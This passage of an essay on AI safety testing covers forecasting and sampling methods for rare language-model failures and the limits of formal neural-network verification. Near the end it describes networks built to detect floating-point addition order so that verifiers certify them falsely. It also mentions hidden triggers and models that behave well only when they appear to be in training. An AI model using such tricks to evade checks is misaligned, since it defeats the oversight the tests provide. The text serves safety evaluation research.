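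A majority vote can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to correlated errors, but weaker models outvoting the best one could also explain some of it.

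Redundancy therefore can't replace testing of the combined system. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Assuming independence would then give an estimate of about three joint failures in 100 million hours, more than 300 times too low. To support a joint failure rate of one in 10,000 queries without assuming independence, a developer needs about 30,000 tests of the combined system with no joint failure, the same number as for a single model.

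## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Counting failures uses only whether each test passed, so 30,000 tests without a failure can't show that the failure rate is below about one in 10,000. But one passing test may come much closer to failure than another, and testers can often measure how close. Some methods extrapolate from these near misses to failures that nobody has seen yet. Others use them to steer sampling towards inputs or answers where failures are more common.

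### Elicitation probability

Suppose a developer samples a model's responses to two harmful requests a million times each, and one request produces a harmful answer 100 times while the other never does. An ordinary test, which samples each request once, would almost certainly produce two refusals. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore recorded each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a response sampled for that query shows a specified behaviour.

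An answer with a probability of one in a million appears only about once in a million samples, so measuring small probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. In most of their experiments, the researchers instead chose one harmful text per topic and calculated its probability from the model's next-token probabilities. If a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.001, the probability of the whole text is their product, one in a million. This calculation takes a single pass through the model, but it leaves out every other wording of the same content.

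They then converted each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. A straight line through the scores can therefore continue indefinitely without forecasting a probability above 1.

### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel, partly by analogy with the regular way in which language models improve with more training. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, this assumption makes its logarithm a straight line at high scores:

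ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Let Q(n) be the score that only one query in n exceeds. Then S(Q(n)) is 1/n, which gives:

ln(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

−ln n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The researchers estimate a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. They then insert a larger n and convert the score back into a probability:

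p(n) = exp(−exp(−Q(n)))

Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 queries, the top 1 per cent have an elicitation probability p of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1 per cent have one of at least 10⁻⁴. Between these thresholds, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so a tenfold increase in the number of queries divides it by 1.5. On the fitted line, each further tenfold increase divides it by 1.5 again.

| Number of queries | −ln p | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
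|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% | forecast |

The paper's solution for Q(n) has ln n − b, but the derivation gives ln n + b. This looks like a misprint. With the printed sign, the forecast for the worst of 10,000 queries would be 99 per cent, and the formula would not reproduce the two measured values.

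The same line yields forecasts of three kinds of risk. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, as in the table. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the example gives about one query in 51,000. Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one answer shows the behaviour if the model answers each of n queries once:

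1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63 per cent.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They fitted the line using samples of 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with results on larger sets. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table shows the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

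| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

When the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all settings, 72 per cent of the worst-query forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent figure, the other 28 per cent missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. Many of the probabilities were so small that even a miss that large made little practical difference, and the average error in worst-query risk was below two percentage points.

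The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34 per cent of cases, and the bell curve underestimated it in 72 per cent. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time, so the line tends to overestimate the risk.

In a more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted every answer that contained a relevant keyword. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of only 0.17 powers of ten, but the probabilities were much larger, and the average error was 17 percentage points. The method also worked on harmless queries. When the researchers gave a model different instructions for its role and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, forecasts of the highest probability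 of a bad choice were off by an average of five percentage points.

None of these tests covered a deployment more than 1,000 times larger than the evaluation. Jones and colleagues expect the forecasts to extend to billions of queries, since that is only slightly further along a logarithmic scale, but they have not tested this. They also drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, so the results don't show whether the forecasts hold when users change what they ask or attackers adapt to the model.

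### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling doesn't extrapolate. Testers draw inputs from a distribution q in which failures are common, and give each failure a weight that corrects for this. If D(x) is the probability of input x in real use, the failure rate is:

r = average over samples from q of [D(x) / q(x)] × [1 if x fails, otherwise 0]

Suppose a phrase occurs in one real query in a million and always causes a failure. A tester draws 1,000 queries from a distribution that includes the phrase half the time and otherwise matches real use. About 500 of them fail, and each failure is weighted by the phrase's frequency in real use divided by its frequency in the test, which is 0.000001/0.5, or two in a million. The weights add up to about 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 samples gives the correct failure rate of one in a million. Plain sampling would need about a million queries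 to see one failure. But the tester must already know the phrase or have a way to find it.

When the query is fixed, only the model's answer varies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often that answer is harmful. A vector is added to the model's internal numbers to make it less likely to refuse. Then 1,000 answers per query are sampled from this altered model, and each harmful one is weighted by how much less likely the original model is to write it. The estimates generally agreed with brute-force sampling. In similar tests on flattery and invented facts, the method had a much lower error than plain sampling did with the same number of answers, especially when the bad answers were rare. It could supply the elicitation probabilities for a forecast without limiting the developer to one wording.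 However, it will miss harmful answers that the original model sometimes gives but the altered one almost never does.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the simpler problem of estimating how often a small transformer would rank a particular token highest when given random text, such as a string of unrelated English words. They chose tokens whose probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion runs per type of text, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

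Their importance sampling methods use gradients to find input tokens that raise the target token's score. If these methods find no input that triggers the target, their estimate is zero, so the researchers also tried a method that doesn't need such an input. It splits the network's final internal vector into two parts and assumes that the parts vary independently. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 observations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target.

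Wu and Hilton found importance sampling the most accurate, followed by the recombination method. But before scoring the estimates, they adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because their error measure is undefined for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the unadjusted estimates on the same models. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and recombination was the strongest of the older methods, although it tended to overestimate. The unadjusted comparison is the better guide for a tester, who would not have the true probabilities needed to make the adjustment.

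Wu and Hilton use a cryptographic hash function to illustrate the potential of methods that don't search for a trigger. The function turns any input into a string of 256 apparently random bits. Finding an input that gives a particular string is practically impossible, but because we know how the function was designed, we can easily estimate the probability that a random input gives it as one in 2²⁵⁶. The recombination method assumes independence, and we have no similar knowledge of a trained network to support that assumption, which may explain why the method overestimates.

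### Approaching failure in stages

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of more common events. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied it to image classifiers and other small networks. For an image of a cat, the measure of closeness to failure could be the highest score of any wrong label minus the score for "cat". The network fails when this difference reaches zero.

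The procedure starts with 10,000 random inputs and keeps the tenth with the highest margins. It copies these until there are 10,000 again, then changes each copy slightly 1,000 times and rejects any change that takes it below the margin of the worst survivor. It then selects the top tenth of the new set, and so on until the threshold reaches zero. Suppose that this takes twelve rounds of selection and that 30 per cent of the final set fail. The estimated failure rate is:

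0.1¹² × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻¹³

The calculation needs about 120 million runs of the network. Plain sampling would need about three trillion runs to see one failure on average.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had already formally proved that 172 of 500 stated properties could fail and 328 could not. Splitting found a failure for all 172 and none for the rest, typically in about three seconds per property. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs took about three minutes and missed eight of the rarest failures. On an image network with about two million weights, splitting agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare.

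Small random changes are harder to make in text than in images, because replacing one token can change the whole meaning. Parulekar and Liu avoid this problem by changing the network's final internal vector instead of the text. Their estimates were less biased than those from recombination but more scattered from one token to another. If underestimates do much more harm than overestimates, recombination can still be the better choice because it tends to overestimate. Both methods may count internal vectors that no actual text would produce. The models had at most four layers, and at a probability of one in a billion, the "true" value was based on only about four observed cases.

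*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea while a model writes an answer. At intervals, the method uses the model's internal vectors to pick out the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in the rare behaviour, and moves sampling effort to them. In a weighted scheme of this kind, each of ten copies of an unfinished answer gets a tenth of its weight, so the extra copies don't inflate the estimate. All the text comes from the original model, so the method doesn't require an altered one. The paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on safety tasks, for both small and modern large models.

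### Combining proof with sampling

Most of these methods give an estimate without a guaranteed upper bound. Ray and Thakkar, whose safety monitor showed how a partial proof reduces the number of tests, provide a bound. Their tool divides a program's inputs into regions and, for each one, either proves how the program behaves or samples its behavior. The margin of error is the sampling uncertainty plus the total probability of the regions neither proved nor sampled. At each step, the tool chooses the action that should reduce this margin most relative to the effort required.

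For a target of one failure in a billion inputs, a proof that covers all but a millionth of real use would cut the failure-free tests needed from three billion to 3,000. This figure comes from arithmetic, not an experiment. On 126 small benchmark programs, the tool gave an exact answer for 59, while plain sampling gave none. However, plain sampling had a smaller median margin of error (0.0005 compared with 0.0030) and was better on 62 of the programs. Like the rule of three, the bound assumes that the distribution of real inputs is known.

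### Faults with their own trigger

The decisive objection to forecasting from near misses is that a latent fault may not produce any. In the earlier example, the forecast for the worst of a million queries was 6.5 per cent. If one query in a million also contains a bad token that makes the model fail every time, an evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 99.9 per cent chance of not including the token, which would leave the ten highest scores and the forecast unchanged. But a million real queries have a 63 per cent chance of including the token at least once, in which case the worst-query risk is 100 per cent.

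On a graph of ln S(ψ), the true curve would follow the fitted line almost down to a share of one in a million and then level off. Nothing in the first 1,000 queries indicates where it levels off. Extreme value theory doesn't solve the problem, because its results hold as the number of queries grows without limit, and the evaluation may be far too small for them to apply.

Splitting and importance sampling can both miss a failure if they rely on near misses to find it. In the program that fails only on the number 0xdeadbeef, the next number works correctly, so a search gets no sign that it is close. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss failures confined to a very small set of inputs. Ray and Thakkar's bound is safer because it counts any region the tool hasn't examined as a possible failure. But their way of finding regions doesn't carry over directly to neural networks.

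One reply is that neural networks are smoother than ordinary programs, so a fault that needs a trigger may leave traces in their internal vectors even when the trigger is absent. Wu and Hilton hope that rare-output estimates could eventually expose a model that behaves well only when it appears to be in training. They propose an input distribution broad enough to give every possible real input some probability. Their experiments don't test whether this would work, and the traces would have to be visible on the inputs testers sample.

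These methods can therefore work for faults whose risk varies gradually from one input to another. The best-supported case is a tendency to answer harmful requests. Some wordings come closer to getting an answer than others, and Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts against larger samples. Rounding errors that reverse a close choice between two tokens are another plausible case, because the gap between the tokens' scores measures how close the model is to changing its answer. The methods are less certain to work for faults that fine-tuning has hidden behind a cue. A forecast could reveal such a fault if the bad behaviour still has a small probability without the cue, but not if the behaviour requires the cue.

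To find faults with an isolated trigger, testers need to vary the trigger. Scanning the vocabulary exposes a bad token without any extrapolation. Running the same few prompts at every batch size might reveal a bug that appears only at certain batch sizes. Elicitation probabilities measured at one batch size don't help find such a bug, however many queries the tester uses.

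## What formal verification can prove

Random tests will almost certainly miss a program's failure on the single number 0xdeadbeef, but a proof that covers every 32-bit number has to include it. Formal verification of a neural network is a mathematical proof that every input in a stated set gives an output with a stated property. If D is the set of inputs, f the network and P the set of acceptable outputs, the claim is:

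for every x in D, f(x) is in P

The most common claim is that a network is robust to small changes in its input. For example, D might contain every picture in which no pixel differs from a given photograph by more than 1/255 of the pixel range, and the property is that the network gives all of them the same label. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) explain in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can answer "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if every claim it calls true is true, and complete if it calls every true claim true. A verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. A tester who answers "true" after finding no failure is complete but not sound, because they will accept every true claim and some false ones.

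Randomised smoothing is a compromise between proof and testing. In the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, a program adds random noise to an input many times and takes the label that the network gives most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and this label has a probability of at least p, which must be above one half, the majority label stays the same for every input within this distance:

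R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the distance is about 1.16. But the program has to estimate p from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9 per cent. The guarantee also covers only the majority vote, not the original network.

### Interval bounds by hand

The simplest sound method replaces each number in the network with an interval that contains every value it could take. Consider a network with two inputs, two rectified units, which turn negative numbers into zero, and one output:

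h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

y = h₂ − h₁ + 0.5

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and we want to prove that y is always at least 0.25. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The sum lies between 0 and 2, and so does h₂. The lowest y that these intervals allow is 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, which is too low to prove the claim.

The claim is still true. The bound of −0.5 combines h₂ = 0, which requires both inputs to be 0, with h₁ = 1, which requires x₁ to be 1. Intervals don't record that both units depend on the same inputs.

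Linear bounds keep some of this information, because they express each limit as a formula in the inputs. When x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ is never above the straight line (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so h₂ equals it exactly. This gives:

y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + 0.5 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂

The right-hand side is never below 0. This is better than −0.5 but still doesn't reach 0.25.

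Splitting the problem into two cases completes the proof. If x₁ is at most x₂, then h₁ is 0 and y is x₁ + x₂ + 0.5. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₁ is x₁ − x₂ and y is 2x₂ + 0.5. Either way, y is at least 0.5.

Interval bounds get looser with depth because each layer starts from the loose intervals of the one before. Suppose one layer, ignoring rectified units, turns a and b into a + b and a − b. The next layer takes half the sum and half the difference of those results, which recovers a and b. If a and b start between −1 and 1, the computed intervals after both layers run from −2 to 2, although the true range is still −1 to 1. After ten such pairs of layers, the intervals are 1,024 times as wide as the true range.

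### Exact methods and branching

A verifier could get an exact answer by splitting every rectified unit into its two cases, but the number of combinations doubles with each unit. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoids most of this splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Reluplex first lets some units violate the rule that their output is max(0, input), then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a unit into cases only if repairs keep failing.

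Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete. This means nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in reasonable time as networks grow, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The proof builds logic puzzles into networks, so a verifier fast enough for every network would also solve every puzzle quickly. But the result concerns the worst cases, and many practical ones are easier.

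Most leading verifiers now use branch and bound, the procedure in the worked example. They compute bounds quickly, split the problem only where the bounds are too loose, and repeat. The most successful is α,β-CROWN, maintained by a team led from the University of Illinois. When a rectified unit could be on or off, several straight lines can serve as a lower limit for its output, and the α part of the method adjusts their slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. The β part uses the condition of each split, such as "x₁ is at most x₂", when recomputing the bounds. A GPU can process many of the resulting cases at once.

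### How much verifiers can solve

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports 13 tools and 30 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 per cent), proving the claim in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the sets.

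| Networks | Weights | Claim | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Turn advice obeys a safety rule | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rephrasing keeps the class | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small pixel changes keep the label | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 200 |
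| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small pixel changes keep the label | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Pixel changes keep the label | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small pixel changes keep the label | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 200 |

Verification has become much faster since Reluplex. The first attempts on ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of about two minutes per problem.

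VGG-16 is a very large network, but each of the 18 proofs about it covers only images close to one picture, and some allow only a single pixel to change. They don't show how the network treats any other photograph. Which networks and claims a verifier can handle therefore matters more than the number of weights.

Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. One of the competition's CIFAR-10 classifiers, which its developer trained with verification in mind, labels 83.5 per cent of test pictures correctly. For 66.0 per cent of test pictures, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stays correct under any pixel change of up to 2/255. For another network, trained for changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Ordinary networks label more than 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

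Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. This result deserves little trust, because the people who built the set had removed most images with known counterexamples. A tool that wrongly reported a proof for every problem would therefore rarely be caught. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other sets. The organisers want every verifier to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

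### Why transformers are harder

The network in the worked example multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights, but attention multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input. If a query and a key both equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, their product is x², which lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two factors as independent, so it allows any product from −1 to 1.

Softmax makes the bounds looser still. Suppose two tokens have attention scores between 0 and 2. Each token's weight then lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If both tokens have a value of 10, the weighted average is exactly 10, because the weights add up to 1. But interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent and gives a range from 2.4 to 17.6.

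*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) notes that softmax and layer normalisation involve exponentials and divisions, so a verifier can't express them exactly with linear formulas. Bound propagation remains sound for such models but may fail to prove true claims. To measure how much the method misses, the paper compares the largest region it can certify with the smallest change an attack needs to cause a failure, since the true limit must lie between the two.

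Text poses a different problem because words are discrete, with no intermediate values between them. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a sound verifier that can only query the model may have to try a number of texts proportional to the total number possible, which is as infeasible as exhaustive testing.

To avoid listing every text, researchers usually prove a claim about a continuous region of embeddings. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, enclose the embeddings of each word's synonyms in the smallest convex shape that contains them. If each of ten words has five synonyms, there are about 60 million versions of the sentence, and one region covers them all. But the region also contains vectors that belong to no word, and a proof may fail because of one of these even though no user could type it.

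Developers could instead train a model so that its output can never change much faster than its input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that such limits become too pessimistic when multiplied across layers. If each of 30 layers can at most double a change, the limit for the whole model is a factor of about a billion. A tight limit would also stop attention from concentrating on one token, as many tasks require it to do.

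### The largest transformers so far

The transformers in the competition's vision set have two or three layers and use a simpler kind of normalisation instead of layer normalisation. A set of image generators includes some transformer-based networks, and its networks have up to 68 million weights. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the generator set's 21 problems, but these networks take only five input numbers, so the proofs have to cover far fewer dimensions than a picture or a text has.

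The largest results for language models concern single parts of a model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, and in the second layer of the larger GPT-2 medium. The proofs for GPT-2 cover small regions around five example inputs. CROWN's linear bounds were tighter than plain interval bounds on small models but looser on GPT-2, so a method that works on small models may not work on larger ones.

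Ladner and Althoff also worked on GPT-2, one layer at a time. They studied how closely a sparse autoencoder, the tool that breaks a model's internal vectors into readable features, reconstructs those vectors when synonyms replace words in the input. In layer 1, they could typically prove that no entry of the reconstructed vector was wrong by more than 1. The error was larger in later layers, and attacks confirmed that loose bounds were not the only cause.

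According to one paper, verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". The paper therefore builds a new region for each layer from vectors that the model produced for changed sentences, instead of carrying one region through from the input. The resulting proofs for separate layers don't combine into a proof about the whole model, because the output of one layer may fall outside the region assumed for the next.

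DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model in common use, has 671 billion weights, about 5,400 times as many as GPT-2 and nearly nine million times as many as the largest network in the vision transformer set. Faster hardware alone won't close this gap, because the bounds also get looser as networks get deeper.

No method can prove that a model is robust to synonyms if it isn't, so a better verifier might only show that the claim is false. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym, GPT-2's most likely next token changed in 21 per cent of cases.

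### What a proof about the weights leaves out

The lack of a specification is a bigger obstacle for proof than for testing. A tester can ask a person whether an answer is acceptable, but a verifier needs an exact definition of "acceptable" before it starts.

The sentence classifiers in the competition recognise, for example, when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, so that the chatbot can answer honestly. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. As a substitute for checking every possible rephrasing, the verifiers try to prove that every point in a box around the known rephrasings gets the same class. The 418 proofs cover every point in their boxes, but they don't cover the language model that produced the numbers or a rephrasing that falls outside its box. The 662 counterexamples are not necessarily real failures, since a point in the box may not correspond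 to any sentence.

Even an exact claim may not hold on real hardware, because verifiers normally assume exact real-number arithmetic. On a computer, rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. In an example from Szász and colleagues, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic that rounds down if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it adds 2⁵³ and −2⁵³ first.

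An attacker can build a sum whose result depends on the order of addition into a network and use it as a switch. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic always calculates the sum as 1 and proves that the network behaves well. On hardware that adds the terms in a different order, rounding makes the sum 0, and the switch reverses the network's answers. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic, and these misled every verifier the team tested. Running the verifier at higher precision doesn't help, because the proof would still be about a network that uses exact arithmetic.

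These networks were built with malicious intent, so the result doesn't show how often rounding invalidates a proof about a network built in good faith. If a proof leaves a wide margin, as the bound of 0.5 did for a target of 0.25, ordinary rounding is unlikely to matter, but certainty would also require a bound on the rounding error.

There are several partial remedies. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number has the same number of digits after the point, because its rounding error has a known limit. They also prove that intervals can safely bound the actual output if the order of additions that gives the most extreme results is known. Batch-invariant kernels fix the order of additions, so they could make such proofs easier. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the floating-point calculation directly.

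Under the stricter rules of the 2026 competition, a counterexample has to satisfy the input conditions exactly, and the organisers run it in one fixed software environment. They accept a counterexample whose output misses the required condition by up to 0.0001, but they don't use it to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues admit that borderline cases may still depend on the software that runs the network.

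A proof about the weights also doesn't cover the program that serves them. When a compiler bug at Anthropic removed the most probable token, users received bad answers, but any theorem about Claude's weights would still have been true. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, so the verifier has to start again.

### Proposals for guaranteed safety

Many supporters of formal methods can accept most of these objections because they don't plan to verify a large model's weights. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes the best-known programme. It requires a mathematical model of how actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that gives checkable evidence that the system meets the specification. In one version, a large, untrusted model proposes an action together with a proof that it is safe. A much smaller program checks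 the proof and blocks the action if the check fails.

A latent fault, such as a bad token or a hidden trigger, could still make the large model propose something dangerous or useless, but the checker would block any action without a valid proof. Developers wouldn't have to find the fault in advance, but they would have to trust the checker, the specification and the model of the world, any of which could contain faults of its own.

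Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. The threats that worry people most, such as an engineered disease, involve biology and human behaviour that nobody can model precisely enough for a proof. This is a strong objection to guarantees for a general assistant, but a weaker one for narrow tasks in which engineers already trust the equations.

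Predicting settings for a power grid is one such task. In one set of competition problems, networks predict these settings, and each claim is that the settings don't violate physical limits by more than a tolerance. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 claims and refuted six. Even here, though, the problems' designers say that the changes in demand they allow don't exactly match physical laws.

Dickson also doubts that AI will make proofs much easier to produce soon, but the competition provides some evidence against this view. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. It solved 3,108 problems in the main track, only 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. However, making tools easier to build doesn't solve the problem of modelling the world.

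Jason Gross and colleagues tried to make proofs about transformers shorter by first working out how the model does its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), they trained one-layer transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. Running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy, but four numbers from 0 to 63 give about 17 million inputs. A proof that uses the model's mechanism can treat many inputs together, although it usually guarantees a lower accuracy than the model actually has.

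In a comparison of 102 kinds of proof, a more faithful understanding of the network's mechanism gave tighter bounds. This approach is attractive because it bounds accuracy over a whole distribution of inputs, which is close to the residual failure rate that testers want to know. The main obstacle was small, apparently random errors in the weights. Each had little effect in practice, but the proofs had to assume that they all combined in the worst possible way. The poor match that Ladner and Althoff found in GPT-2's later layers suggests that this problem would be worse in larger models.

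Formal proof has worked best on conventional software. CompCert is a C compiler whose central parts have a machine-checked proof of correctness. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers on randomly generated programs. They found that all the other compilers silently produced wrong code for some programs. In CompCert, they found such bugs only in parts that the proof didn't cover, even after about six years of processor time spent on testing.

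Much of the code around a language model can also be formally verified, because its correct behaviour has an exact definition. A developer could prove, at least for ideal arithmetic, that a mask hides all later tokens or that attention gives the same result with and without a cache. The second proof would have failed on the BERT code, exposing its position bug even if no one had thought to test those two settings together.
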